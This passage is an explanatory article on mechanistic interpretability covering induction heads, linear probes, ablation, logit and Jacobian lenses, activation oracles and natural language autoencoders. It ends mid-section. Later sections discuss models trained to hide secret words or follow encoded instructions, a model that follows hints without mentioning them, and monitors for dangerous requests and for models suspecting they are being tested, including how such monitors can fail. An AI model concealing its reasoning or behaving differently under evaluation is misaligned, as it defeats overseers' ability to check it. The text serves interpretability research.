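# Why single tokens and single components explain little about a large language model, and how interacting parts are studied together

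## How a transformer spreads one computation over many tokens and parts

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Nearly all of the well-known ones are transformers, a design from 2017 in which a stack of layers repeatedly revises a list of numbers for each word or word piece. Engineers choose the design and the training procedure, but training sets the weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the network computes. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to work out how a model gets from its input to its output by studying its weights and the numbers it produces while it runs.

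A transformer usually spreads a job over several words and several parts, so an explanation that stops at one of them can be incomplete or wrong. Many explanations in this field point at one small thing, such as a neuron that responds to French, an attention head that copies names, or a vector at one word from which a researcher can read off the answer. Some of these explanations hold up, but Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks "do not naturally decompose into architectural components" such as neurons, heads and layers.

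### From text to a prediction

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 50,000. A lookup table then supplies a starting vector, called the embedding, for the token at each place in the text, or token position. The embedding is a list of numbers, which has some hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

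Layers then revise these vectors one after another. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from other positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which consists of neurons and works on each position separately. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a position's vector and applies a simple nonlinear function to it. In the original transformer, this function replaced negative sums with zero. The neuron then multiplies its own fixed vector by the result and adds it to the position's vector. The number a neuron computes and the vector a head computes are both called activations. A component is any part of the network that researchers study as a unit.

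The model multiplies the final vector at the last position by one more matrix, which gives a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

### A running sum

Heads and MLP layers never overwrite the vector at a position. They add to it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel, since it does no processing itself and all layers communicate through it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the sum out. For a model with L layers, the vector at one position ends up as:

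final vector = embedding + Σ (attention output of layer k + MLP output of layer k), for k = 1 to L

A layer's attention output is the sum of its heads' outputs. Because the step from the final vector to the logits is linear, the score of any token is also a sum. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) shows that this score equals one contribution from each head, one from each MLP layer and one from the embedding. These contributions do not necessarily show how much credit each part deserves for the prediction.

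A later component receives only the sum of what earlier components added, although a researcher can examine each contribution separately. For example, using vectors of two numbers, if one head adds (2, 1) and another adds (1, −1), the next layer receives (3, 0). It would receive the same vector, and process it in the same way, if the two heads had added (5, 4) and (−2, −4).

Nonlinear functions make each component's effect depend more strongly on the others. Take a neuron that outputs the amount by which its input exceeds 1.5, and otherwise zero. If two heads each raise its input by 1, the neuron outputs 0.5. With only one of the heads, it outputs zero, so there is no sensible way to divide the 0.5 between them. Layer normalisation, a rescaling step before each block, has a milder effect of the same kind. It divides the vector by the spread of its entries, so a large addition from one component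 shrinks what all the others contributed.

Later components can still separate some of the terms added to the stream, because each component reads it through a matrix that responds to some directions and ignores others. An attention head often works with only 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can easily write in directions that do not overlap, and a later component can then read one head's output and ignore the other's. But the stream has limited space, since an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway up a 50-layer model, the neurons that have already written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by 100 to 1, and just as many will read from it later. They also saw hints that some neurons and heads free up space by reading what an earlier layer wrote and adding its negative.

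### Why the vector at a word is about more than the word

MLP layers keep each position to itself, so whatever reaches a position from the rest of the text arrives through attention. An attention head computes three vectors at each position: a query, a key and a value. To produce its output at position i, it compares the query there with the key at every position j up to and including i, by multiplying the two entry by entry and adding up. Softmax turns these scores into weights aᵢⱼ that sum to 1. A head "attends to" the positions that get large weights. Its output at position i is then:

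Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · W xⱼ

Here xⱼ is the residual stream at position j, and W is a fixed matrix that combines the value and output steps. Queries and keys determine where the information comes from, while W determines which information moves and in what form.

After a layer or two, the vector at a word also holds information about other words. Elhage and colleagues avoid the older name "embedding" partly because they believe the vector often devotes some of its space to other tokens. The vector can also lose information about its own word if a later component cancels part of it. In models of this type, the heads at each word take information only from that word and the words before it. In "She sat on the bank of the river", nothing at "bank" can therefore reflect "river", at any layer. If the model uses "river" to compute which kind of bank this is, it must do so at a position after "bank".

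Within a single layer of attention, one head can link three tokens: the one it attends to, the current one, and a next token whose score it raises. Because the head handles these links separately, it can also favour odd combinations. Elhage and colleagues describe a head that raises the score of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". The same head must then also favour "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

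### Two heads that copy together

More flexible behaviour comes from heads in different layers, connected through the residual stream. The best-understood case is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues found in small models with two attention layers and no MLPs. Take this made-up text, and count each word and the full stop as one token:

*Dr Quell sat beside Mr Osk. Everyone thanked Dr*

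A good guess for the next token is "Quell". The model is very unlikely to have learned in training that "Quell" follows "Dr", so it has to rely on the earlier text. At position 10, the second "Dr", it needs the token that followed the first "Dr", which is at position 2. But the starting vector at position 2 encodes "Quell" and contains nothing that matches "Dr". *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) attributes the need for two layers to this initial lack of shared information between the token to copy and the current token.

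At every position, a previous-token head in the first layer attends to the position just before and copies that token's identity into a separate part of the residual stream. Position 2 now holds both "Quell" and the information that the previous token was "Dr". In the second layer, the induction head forms a query from "Dr" at position 10 and compares it with keys built from the copied identities.

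| Position | Token | Note from the previous-token head | Match with "Dr" at position 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dr | none | weak |
| 2 | Quell | previous token was "Dr" | strong |
| 3 | sat | previous token was "Quell" | weak |
| 6 | Osk | previous token was "Mr" | weak |
| 10 | Dr | previous token was "thanked" | weak |

In symbols, let e(t) stand for the part of the stream that encodes a position's own token, and p(t) for the part that holds the note about the token before it. If M is the matrix that merges the query and key steps, the attention score between position 10 and position j has two pieces (the note at position 10 itself plays no part here):

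score(10, j) = e(Dr) · M e(tⱼ) + e(Dr) · M p(tⱼ₋₁)

In an induction head the second piece dominates, and it is large only at position 2, where the previous token was "Dr". The head therefore puts most of its attention weight on that position, and its output matrix converts the "Quell" in the vector there into a higher logit for "Quell". Elhage and colleagues call the connection K-composition, because one head's output goes into another head's keys. The mechanism does not depend on which words occur, and in their tests it also worked on repeated sequences of random tokens.

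By itself, the previous-token head attends one step back in every text, whether or not anything repeats, and does the same at "sat" and "thanked" as at "Quell". Nothing it adds at position 10 favours "Quell". Someone who sorted heads by their attention patterns would probably classify it as a word-order head. Elhage and colleagues write that someone who didn't know about the connection "would totally misunderstand" its role.

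The induction head reveals more on its own. In a running model it visibly attends from "Dr" to "Quell" and raises the score of "Quell", and Elhage and colleagues grant that this explains the model's behaviour for quite a few tokens. But the pattern doesn't show why the head attends to "Quell". Without information from the layer below, the head has nothing to match and only copies whatever it attends to. Many heads copy, including 10 of the 12 in their one-layer model, which had no induction heads. The attention pattern is not enough by itself either. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) studied which training examples build up an induction head, and identified them less well when it scored heads on attention alone than when it also counted what the heads wrote.

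Gradients can also miss the connection. A gradient measures how much the output would change after a tiny change inside the model. When the induction head already puts nearly all its attention weight on "Quell", a tiny change to the key there barely affects the output. The first "Dr" therefore gets a low gradient-based score, even though the whole prediction depends on it.

The two-head account describes a minimal version of the mechanism. After fixing a bug in their software, the 2021 researchers found that two of the induction heads in their example model also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, shows signs of dividing the work differently. An earlier head at position 10 would find the first "Dr" and copy its position, and the later head would attend to the next position, position 2. The later head's attention pattern would look much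 the same under either mechanism. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) examines masked diffusion models, which fill in blanks anywhere in a text. The position that needs a token holds only a blank, so earlier heads have to help build the query as well as the key.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, asked how much of this carries over to larger models. They followed 34 models through training and ran more than 50,000 tests that removed attention heads. They measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In small attention-only models, almost all of that gain came from induction heads. They also tested the two-part account by altering one-layer models so that the key at each position could blend in the key from the position before, which builds the previous-token head's function into the architecture. The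 altered models showed the sharp improvement seen in deeper models but never in ordinary one-layer models.

They removed no heads from their largest models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, and the evidence for those models was mostly correlational. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) still classes that evidence as primarily behavioural. Some later experiments are more direct. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) set the output of every induction head to zero while three models predicted synthetic token sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. The model with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance, and removing the same number of other heads at random had little effect. In the small models of *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026), previous-token heads and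 induction heads appeared at the same point in training, just as the error dropped, and single-layer models failed the task.

Olsson and colleagues also found heads that pass the random-token test for induction but perform less literal tasks too. One, in layer 7 of a 40-layer model, attends to the matching place in a sentence across English, French and German. Its direct effect favours the correct translation on balance, but it does not always directly raise the score of the right word, even when it attends to the matching one. They guess that later layers have to process its output further, in which case the translation would take more steps than the head's attention pattern suggests.

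### What "emergent" means

Repeating "Quell" is an emergent behaviour in the sense that the whole model does it but no single part does. One head moves information forward by one token, and another matches and copies. The two heads follow the rule "predict whatever came next last time" only when they are connected. Ferrando and colleagues use the word this way when they title a section of their primer "Emergent Multi-component Behavior". Anyone who knows both heads and how they connect can still predict what they will do with a new text.

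"Emergence" more commonly refers to abilities that appear suddenly as models grow or train for longer. Barez and colleagues review a dispute over how many of those jumps are real. Some come from all-or-nothing scoring, which hides steady improvement, while others show up in continuous measures too. Induction is emergent in both senses. It depends on many parts, and the induction heads in the models of Olsson and colleagues formed within a narrow window, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. But a behaviour can also depend on many parts and improve smoothly. Barez and colleagues also cite controlled experiments in which many heads gradually became induction-like, and only their combined effect looked abrupt.

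### Reading, removing and swapping

Heads and neurons are parts of the architecture, but they may not be the best units to study. Sharkey and colleagues point out that both are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. One proposed cause is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. A feature is a property that the network represents, such as "the previous token was Dr", and is usually modelled as a direction in the network's activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a long list, with a penalty for using many at once. The resulting features are also single units, so the same doubts apply to them.

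Researchers can read, remove or swap whichever unit they study. Reading means finding out what information an activation holds, often with a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict a property from activations. In the example, a probe at position 2 after the first layer could detect that the previous token was "Dr", but it could not show that anything later in the model uses this information.

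Removing a component is called ablation. The researcher replaces the component's contribution with zero, with its average, or with its value from another text. Many studies measure the damage with the logit difference, which is the score of the right next token minus the score of a chosen wrong one. Here that could be the score of "Quell" minus the score of "Osk". Suppose an idealised model contains only the two heads and gives a difference of 4. Removing the previous-token head, the induction head, or both lowers the difference to 0, so each of these removals has an effect of 4. The two separate effects add up to 8, twice the original difference. The interaction is the joint effect minus the sum of the separate ones, in this case 4 − 8 = −4.

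Swapping, or activation patching, replaces an activation in one run with its value from another run. Suppose the second text is the same as the first except that it ends in "Mr", so the right answer becomes "Osk". Swapping the induction head's output at the last position from the second run into the original changes the prediction from "Quell" to "Osk". The same swap for the previous-token head has no effect, even though removing that head stops the copying entirely, because the two texts are identical up to their last word and the head's output for those earlier words is the same in both. If the second text had differed in the first "Dr" instead, as in "Prof Quell sat beside Mr Osk. Everyone thanked Dr", the head's output at position 2 would have changed, and swapping it in would have broken the copying.

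## What can be read from the activation of one token

Reading an activation doesn't change the model, and researchers usually do it with a linear probe. Probes take little compute and are often very accurate, so it is easy to overstate what they show.

### Training a linear probe

If a real model with a previous-token head processes the earlier invented text about Dr Quell and Mr Osk, its vector at each surname should contain information about the title before it. A researcher could check this in four steps.

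1. Choose a layer and a position, in this case the residual stream after the first layer, at the surname.
2. Run the model on a few thousand texts. For each one, save the vector h at that position and label it with the title that came before it: Dr, Mr, Mrs or Prof.
3. Fit the probe, softmax(Wh + b), to most of these pairs. W is a matrix with one row per title. Multiplying a row by h entry by entry, adding up, and adding an offset from b gives the score for that title, and softmax turns the four scores into probabilities. Training adjusts W and b until the right title usually gets a high probability. The model's own weights stay fixed.
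4. Measure the probe's accuracy on held-out texts, preferably with surnames that did not occur in its training data.

A probe's accuracy means little by itself. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) gives the example of a score of 87.8, which can't be judged high or low without a comparison. One baseline is the accuracy of always guessing the most common class. A stricter one is the accuracy of a probe on a copy of the model with random weights, because even random features carry a good deal of information about the input.

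A probe can also learn the task itself instead of finding the answer in the vector. With four titles and vectors of 768 numbers, even this small probe has 3,076 numbers to adjust. Belinkov describes a check by Hewitt and Liang (2019), who gave probes a control task with random labels. In a control task for parts of speech, "dog" might always get label 3 and "run" label 7. The model has no reason to represent these labels, so a probe can do well only by memorising which word goes with which label. Hewitt and Liang then defined:

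selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose a linear probe gets 95% on the real task and 70% on the control task, while a probe with an extra nonlinear layer gets 97% and 92%. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies, so it is 25 points for the linear probe and 5 for the nonlinear one. The nonlinear probe is more accurate, but much of its accuracy may come from memorising. In practice, Hewitt and Liang found high selectivity for linear probes and low selectivity for nonlinear ones. Their control task suits properties of single words, and it is less clear how to build one for properties of whole sentences.

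Belinkov cites a 2020 argument by Pimentel and colleagues that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information a vector holds. Using complex probes is reasonable if the goal is to measure the amount of information. But a complex enough probe could work out a sentence's grammar from a vector that only listed its words, and then the probe, not the model, would have done the parsing. A linear probe can compute much less on its own.

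Even a linear probe can succeed by detecting a property that is only correlated with the one being tested. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical probe that predicts each word's grammatical category with 85% accuracy. Many words almost always belong to one category, so the probe may detect only the word's identity. A researcher who concluded from its accuracy that the model represents grammatical categories could be wrong, even if the probe was tested on properly held-out data.

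### Decodable, used, or an explanation

In the Quell text, a probe could recover the note at position 3 (previous token "Quell") as easily as the note at position 2 (previous token "Dr"). Both notes are decodable, meaning a probe can predict them above chance. But in the idealised two-head model, the final prediction of "Quell" depends on the note at position 2 and hardly at all on the note at position 3. An explanation of that prediction would have to include the induction head as well as the note at position 2, and account for why "Quell" scores higher than "Osk".

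Held-out accuracy is evidence that a property is decodable. To show that the model uses the property, researchers have to change it inside the model, for instance by removing it or by activation patching, and see whether the output changes. An explanation of the output must also predict what the model will do with new texts.

Models carry much information that their task doesn't require. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed pictures to three models that process images and text, and asked questions with one-word answers, such as whether the picture contained a blue sphere. Linear probes on the residual stream recovered nearly every property the researchers tested, including the number and colours of the objects in the background. Answering yes or no requires none of this, although a general-purpose model may benefit from keeping it for later questions.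 Some of the unneeded information even reached the output, where probes could reliably recover the sphere's size and material from the highest logits alone.

When a probe gets an answer right and the model gets it wrong, it doesn't follow that the model had the answer and lost it on the way to the output, though researchers are especially tempted to overinterpret probes in this case. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives a two-class counterexample. Let the right answer Z be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the final vector contain Z exactly. From this vector the model computes a score of 0 for class zero and Z − 2 for class one. Class zero always scores higher, so the model answers zero even when Z is 1, although a probe can read Z from the vector.

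| Right answer Z | Score for class zero | Score for class one | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | zero |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | zero |

The model always answers zero, so it is wrong whenever Z is 1. A probe on the final vector gives the right answer in all of these cases. Z can also be read exactly from the score for class one, which is −2 for one value of Z and −1 for the other, so no information about Z is lost between the vector and the scores. The model is wrong because it picks the class with the higher score, and class one never has the higher score.

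Ravulapalli and Chadha also state the general rule. If H stands for the uncertainty about Z that remains, in bits, then:

H(Z given the final vector) ≤ H(Z given the scores) ≤ H(Z given the answer)

In the example, the three values are 0, 0 and 1. A probe that predicts Z better than the model's answer does shows that the vector contains more information about Z than the answer, as expected. Showing that information is lost before the scores requires comparing a probe on the vector with an equally good probe on the scores.

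They tried this on Pythia-1.4B, an open model with public checkpoints from throughout its training. Each trial lists six pairs of a name and a task, adds distracting words, and then asks for the task that goes with one of the names. In one set of 400 trials, the fully trained model was wrong 272 times, and a probe on one of its layers picked the right task in 225 of those cases. This seems to be strong evidence that the model contains the right answer but doesn't output it. They then trained separate probes on the final vector and on the scores of the 25 candidate tasks, and tested both on prompts with new wording. On the 193 prompts that the model got wrong, the probe on the vector was right 14% of the time and the probe on the scores 18%, with no detectable advantage for the vector. This test was weak, because each probe had 20 training examples per class and guessing among the six listed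 tasks would be right about 17% of the time.

### Testing whether the model uses it

An early method for testing use is amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021. They trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech, then deleted from each activation whatever the probe relied on. For a probe with a single direction w, the deletion is:

h′ = h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) w

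After this step the new vector h′ has no component along w. Other directions may still carry the property, so they trained a new probe on what was left, deleted its direction too, and repeated this until linear probes failed. Then they ran the rest of the language model on the altered activations and measured how much worse it predicted words. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. How easily a probe could decode a property poorly predicted how much removing it hurt the model's performance. Deleting a direction also deletes anything else that correlates with it, which limits what the method can show.

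Researchers can also push an activation towards the probe's answer. In trials where the model and the probe disagreed, Ravulapalli and Chadha added a vector half as long as the activation, pointing from the model's answer towards the probe's. In the fully trained Pythia-1.4B, this corrected 174 of 271 errors, while a random vector of the same length corrected 21. Accuracy across all trials rose from 32% to 75%. The later layers clearly respond to a push in this direction, but the experiment doesn't show whether they rely on the direction in an ordinary run.

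Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, asked whether models with more decodable grammar are also better at grammar. They trained three kinds of probe on 32 open models of up to 8 billion parameters. One of these, the structural probe, looks for the sentence's grammatical tree in the distances between word vectors. It learns a matrix B such that, for words i and j,

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ number of steps between i and j in the tree

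The models' behaviour was measured with BLiMP, a set of 67,000 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

The structural probe's scores accounted for about 5% of the differences between models on the full test, which was not statistically significant, and the other two probes did no better. Only one of the 13 kinds of grammatical rule, the agreement of words like "himself" with the noun they refer to, showed a significant relationship. Agarwal and colleagues doubt even this result, because a control probe trained on word meanings rather than grammar also correlated strongly with one of the grammar tests. For some of the hardest pairs, they checked whether the probe had found the link that mattered, such as the one from subject to verb. The probe's result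 on a sentence matched the model's only 40–60% of the time.

With 32 models, the study could easily miss a moderate relationship. It also compares models with each other, so it cannot rule out that some particular model uses the tree a probe finds in it. But it gives a good reason not to treat a high probe score as a measure of a model's grammatical ability.

### Counting apples

Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, used probes and ablation to study a simple failure. Asked how often "apple" appears in a list of ten apples, Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, always answers 8. Venkatesh trained linear probes to predict the number of apples from the activation at the last token, using 13 prompts with 3 to 15 apples and testing each prompt with a probe trained on the other twelve. From the first layer on, the probes captured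 more than 99% of the variation in the count, even at layer 14 of 16, where the wrong answer takes over.

Venkatesh concludes that the model represents the count correctly and that the MLP in layer 14 overwrites it. But each extra apple also makes the prompt one token longer, so a probe that detected only the prompt's length would score just as well. Setting the MLP's output to zero also did not fix the error. The model still answered 8 for nine, ten and eleven apples, and it answered 16 for twelve and fifteen. For eight apples, its answer changed from the correct 8 to 7. So the MLP affects the output, but other parts must also contribute to the error.

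The evidence from the 3-billion-parameter version is better. That model answers 14 when asked to count ten apples, and Venkatesh traced the final step of the error to the MLP in layer 26. Replacing that MLP's output with its average over lists of different words gave the right count for eight, nine and eleven apples, and a count that was off by one for ten, twelve and fifteen. The failure also depends on the form of the list. This model counts ten apples correctly when commas or line breaks separate them, and the smaller model correctly counts ten repetitions of the digit 1.

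### Two standard readings that failed their controls

In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) set out to study how language models represent abstraction, such as the fact that a Labradoodle is a dog. They used two established methods and expected both to work.

Researchers have used attention maps to identify relations between words. If a head at "Labradoodle" attends to "dog", the usual interpretation is that it links the breed to the species. This assumes that the vector at each position still represents the word at that position. When researchers tested this, however, the vectors had become much less similar to the words' starting vectors by the middle layers. The maps also still looked linguistically sensible after they shuffled the starting vectors, swapped positions or added noise to the attention scores, so a map's appearance is poor evidence for what the head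 does. The loss of similarity is weaker evidence against the usual interpretation, because a vector can change a great deal and still contain its word in a form that a probe can decode.

The other method was to predict the properties of things from word vectors. Psychologists have collected lists of properties that people associate with concepts, such as that a dog barks. Abdelhalim and colleagues trained models to predict these lists from the starting vectors of BERT, a 2018 Google language model. They then shuffled the lists, which gave each concept random properties but kept the overall pattern of common and rare ones.

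| Property list | Score with real properties | Score with shuffled properties | Best possible score with real properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| McRae | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Buchanan | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Binder | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.90 |

For the last column, Abdelhalim and colleagues predicted each list from itself, which shows the highest score the method can reach. They describe the shuffled scores as nearly the same as the real ones, and conclude that the method reveals the structure of the data rather than knowledge in the model. But shuffled properties reach only between a third and two fifths of the real scores, so while a good part of the apparent success is an artefact, the word vectors do seem to contain something about the real properties. In a more damaging check, they replaced just the category labels, so that a dog might count as a vehicle, and the score on the McRae list fell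 only from 0.25 to 0.23. A researcher interested in abstraction could therefore get almost the full score from a data set in which the abstractions are wrong.

### Predicting the activation from the property

An ordinary probe predicts a property from an activation. The encoding probe of Shen and colleagues goes the other way and predicts the activation from a set of known properties. They fit it once with all the properties, then again without one of them, and compare the errors:

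contribution of a property = error without it − error with all properties

An encoding probe predicts a model's activations from properties of the input, which makes it possible to compare how prominent those properties are. In wav2vec2, a speech model, leaving out the speech sounds made the activations harder to predict than leaving out the speaker's identity did, so by this measure the speech sounds were more prominent. Ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but these scores do not allow the same comparison because the tasks differ in difficulty and in their number of classes.

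The encoding probe also tests whether grammatical categories are decodable only because words give them away. If they were, leaving them out would make no difference as long as the probe still had the words. Shen and colleagues found that leaving them out made the probe worse at predicting BERT's activations, though leaving out the information about words had a larger effect. So BERT's activations reflect grammar beyond what the individual words account for, at least to the extent that a linear method and standard word vectors capture what the words contribute.

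Shen and colleagues point out that their method is observational. A property can account for much of an activation without affecting the output, or account for little of it and still affect the output, as experiments with the Jacobian lens show.

### Reading activations as words

Probes can find only what their labels describe. Lenses need no labels, because they express an activation in the model's own vocabulary. The logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist published in 2020, applies the model's last step too early. It takes the vector h from a middle layer, normalises it as the model would at the end, and multiplies it by W_U, the matrix that turns final vectors into logits:

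logit lens: softmax(W_U norm(h))

The result is a ranking of tokens, roughly what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. Venkatesh used this lens to find where the wrong count appears. Its results also complicate the claim that the small model had the right count. In the vector that enters layer 14, the top-ranked number was 12 for every list length tested from eight to fifteen, so for ten apples the MLP replaced one wrong number with another. The probe could decode the count from the same layer, but the model's last step would not have turned that vector into the right answer.

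The logit lens assumes that middle layers use the same directions as the last layer, which is a fair approximation near the end of the model and a poor one earlier on. Researchers at Anthropic introduced a correction in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* in 2026. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, first multiplies the vector by a matrix J:

J-lens: softmax(W_U norm(J h))

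People often leave out the normalisation and write softmax(W_U J h). A Jacobian is a table of how much each number in one vector changes when each number in another changes slightly. Here the Jacobian J relates the vector h in the middle layer to the final vectors at the same position and all later ones. The researchers average it over positions and a thousand prompts to get one J for each layer. The logit lens is the special case in which J leaves h unchanged.

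Suppose a middle layer represents France as (1, 0), and later layers move this to (0, 1), the direction W_U uses to score "France". The logit lens applies W_U directly to (1, 0), so "France" scores zero. The J-lens applies J first, and if J captures the move, the result is (0, 1) and W_U gives "France" a positive score.

Because J also covers later positions, the J-lens can find words that the model is not about to produce. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, written at Anthropic's request, gives the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Models look up facts about Jordan at his name, before the text mentions a sport. "Basketball" is an unlikely next token there but a plausible later one. According to the review, including later positions accounts for most of the J-lens's measured advantage over the logit lens.

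To test whether the words the J-lens finds affect the model's answers, the Anthropic team asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the J-lens showed "Soccer". They swapped the "Soccer" part of the activations for an equal amount of "Rugby", and the model answered "Rugby". In a larger test, they split the vectors for various concepts into a part that a few J-lens directions could express and a remainder. The J-lens part made up only 6–7% of a typical concept vector's variance. Swapping that part brought the new concept into the model's top five answers 59% of the time, while an equally strong swap of the remainder did so 5% of the time. So a property's share of an activation, which an encoding probe measures, can poorly predict its effect on the model's output.

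These tests support using the J-lens to find what the model can report, but they don't show that it finds everything the model is working with. It can only name concepts that fit into a single token, and it relies on an average over a thousand prompts, which may not suit the text being read. According to the review, it probably misses some concepts and reports others that are not there. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions contribute so much noise that they corrupt the average. In preliminary experiments, a version that mostly discards these positions found intermediate steps of reasoning more reliably. *J-Lens*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a failed attempt to replicate the method on GPT-2.

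### Descriptions in sentences

A list of words still leaves much to the reader's interpretation. Some newer tools describe an activation in sentences, using a second language model to do it. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained copies of a model to answer questions about the original's activations. The question contains placeholder tokens, and early in the oracle's own processing they add the saved vector v to the oracle's vector h at each placeholder, after scaling it to the same length:

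h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The oracle then answers in ordinary text. Its roughly one million training examples came from tasks with known answers, such as answering questions about the model's instructions, answering yes-or-no questions about a text, and guessing the words before or after the saved activations.

An oracle is in effect a very strong probe, so its answer could be a guess based on general knowledge or on what the activation reveals about the prompt. To make such guessing harder, Karvonen and colleagues tested it on secrets that do not appear in the prompt. Other researchers had trained models to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method based on the model's internals. For models that followed hidden, encoded instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%. The oracle received the activations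 of the whole prompt in these tests, although a single token's activation could work better on the secret-word task.

These scores show that oracles sometimes find information that is hard to get in other ways, but the oracle still missed the secret word about four times out of five. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites earlier findings that oracles often answer even when their confidence is low, and that about half of their free-text answers are too generic to check. It is just as hard to interpret an oracle's failure to mention a concept, because the activation may still contain it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between what an activation contains and what an oracle can put into words, and studies fine-tuned oracles that fail to report particular concepts.

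Natural language autoencoders do without known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. One turns an activation h into a text z, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training reduces the average of:

‖h − rebuilt(z)‖²

In their experiments, the rebuilt vectors captured 60–80% of the variance. But a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description, because the formula doesn't require z to be readable or accurate. The two models could in principle develop a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both on ordinary summaries of the text and penalised the writing model for drifting too far. They found little sign of such a code, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French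 made the reconstructions only slightly worse.

Accuracy is a bigger problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the descriptions' claims about the input text against the text itself. A substantial share were false, and more training did not reduce that share. The false claims were usually related to the text's subject. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that came up at several token positions were more likely to be true. On average, deleting a true claim from a description damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this difference cannot establish whether an individual claim is true.

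None of these checks tests whether the descriptions are accurate about the model's reasoning, so the researchers use interventions and outside evidence for that. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". The description at the line break suggested that the model planned to rhyme it with "rabbit". They edited the description to be about a mouse, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation at that one token. This changed the rhyme about half the time. In another case, early versions of the same model sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

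### When a reliable signal is enough

For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether the model uses the information a probe finds. Shen and colleagues give the example of privacy. If a probe can identify the speaker from a speech model's activations, anyone who obtains the activations can use a probe to do the same. Fedzechkina and colleagues raise the same concern about logits, which some companies let their customers see.

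A monitor that flags dangerous requests can also be useful without any account of how the model works, as long as it is right often enough on new data and raises few enough false alarms. The signal it uses need not cause the behavior it predicts, just as a falling barometer warns a sailor of a storm without causing it. Computation may not be an obstacle either. *Anthropic's J-Lens* (2026), an engineer's analysis, finds that using the J-lens to watch for a small set of words adds almost no computation to generating text.

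I would put the burden of proof elsewhere for a monitor: it should beat simpler signals.

In a comment on the review of the J-lens paper, a reader describes comparing the J-lens with a simple method that only weighs the words in the transcript. Both were used to detect when a model followed hints without mentioning them, which it had learned to do. The J-lens scored 0.746 on held-out data and the simple method scored 0.690, a difference smaller than the margin the reader had set in advance.

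Knowing what a signal depends on still helps predict when it will fail. If a probe meant to detect dangerous intent actually detects certain words, it will pass a held-out test with similar wording but miss the same request in different words. Evidence that the model itself uses the intended property makes this failure less likely but does not rule it out.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built a monitor to detect whether a model suspects that it is being tested. They took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, rather than relying on one, and flagged the transcript if the description at any of them mentioned a test. Nobody can check directly whether a model has this suspicion, so they looked at whether the signal changed when it should. It appeared more often in test transcripts than in real use, and less often after they rewrote the tests to be more realistic. The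 monitor flagged two of 50 real coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing tests.

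## Where in a text a signal can be read, and how to combine positions

A probe reads one vector, from one layer at one token position, so a failed probe is weak evidence about the rest of the text. In the idealised Quell model, a probe after the first layer can recover the title "Dr" at the surname but would do no better than guessing one token later, at "sat". A researcher who probed only at "sat" might conclude that the model had lost the title.

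### Where models collect information

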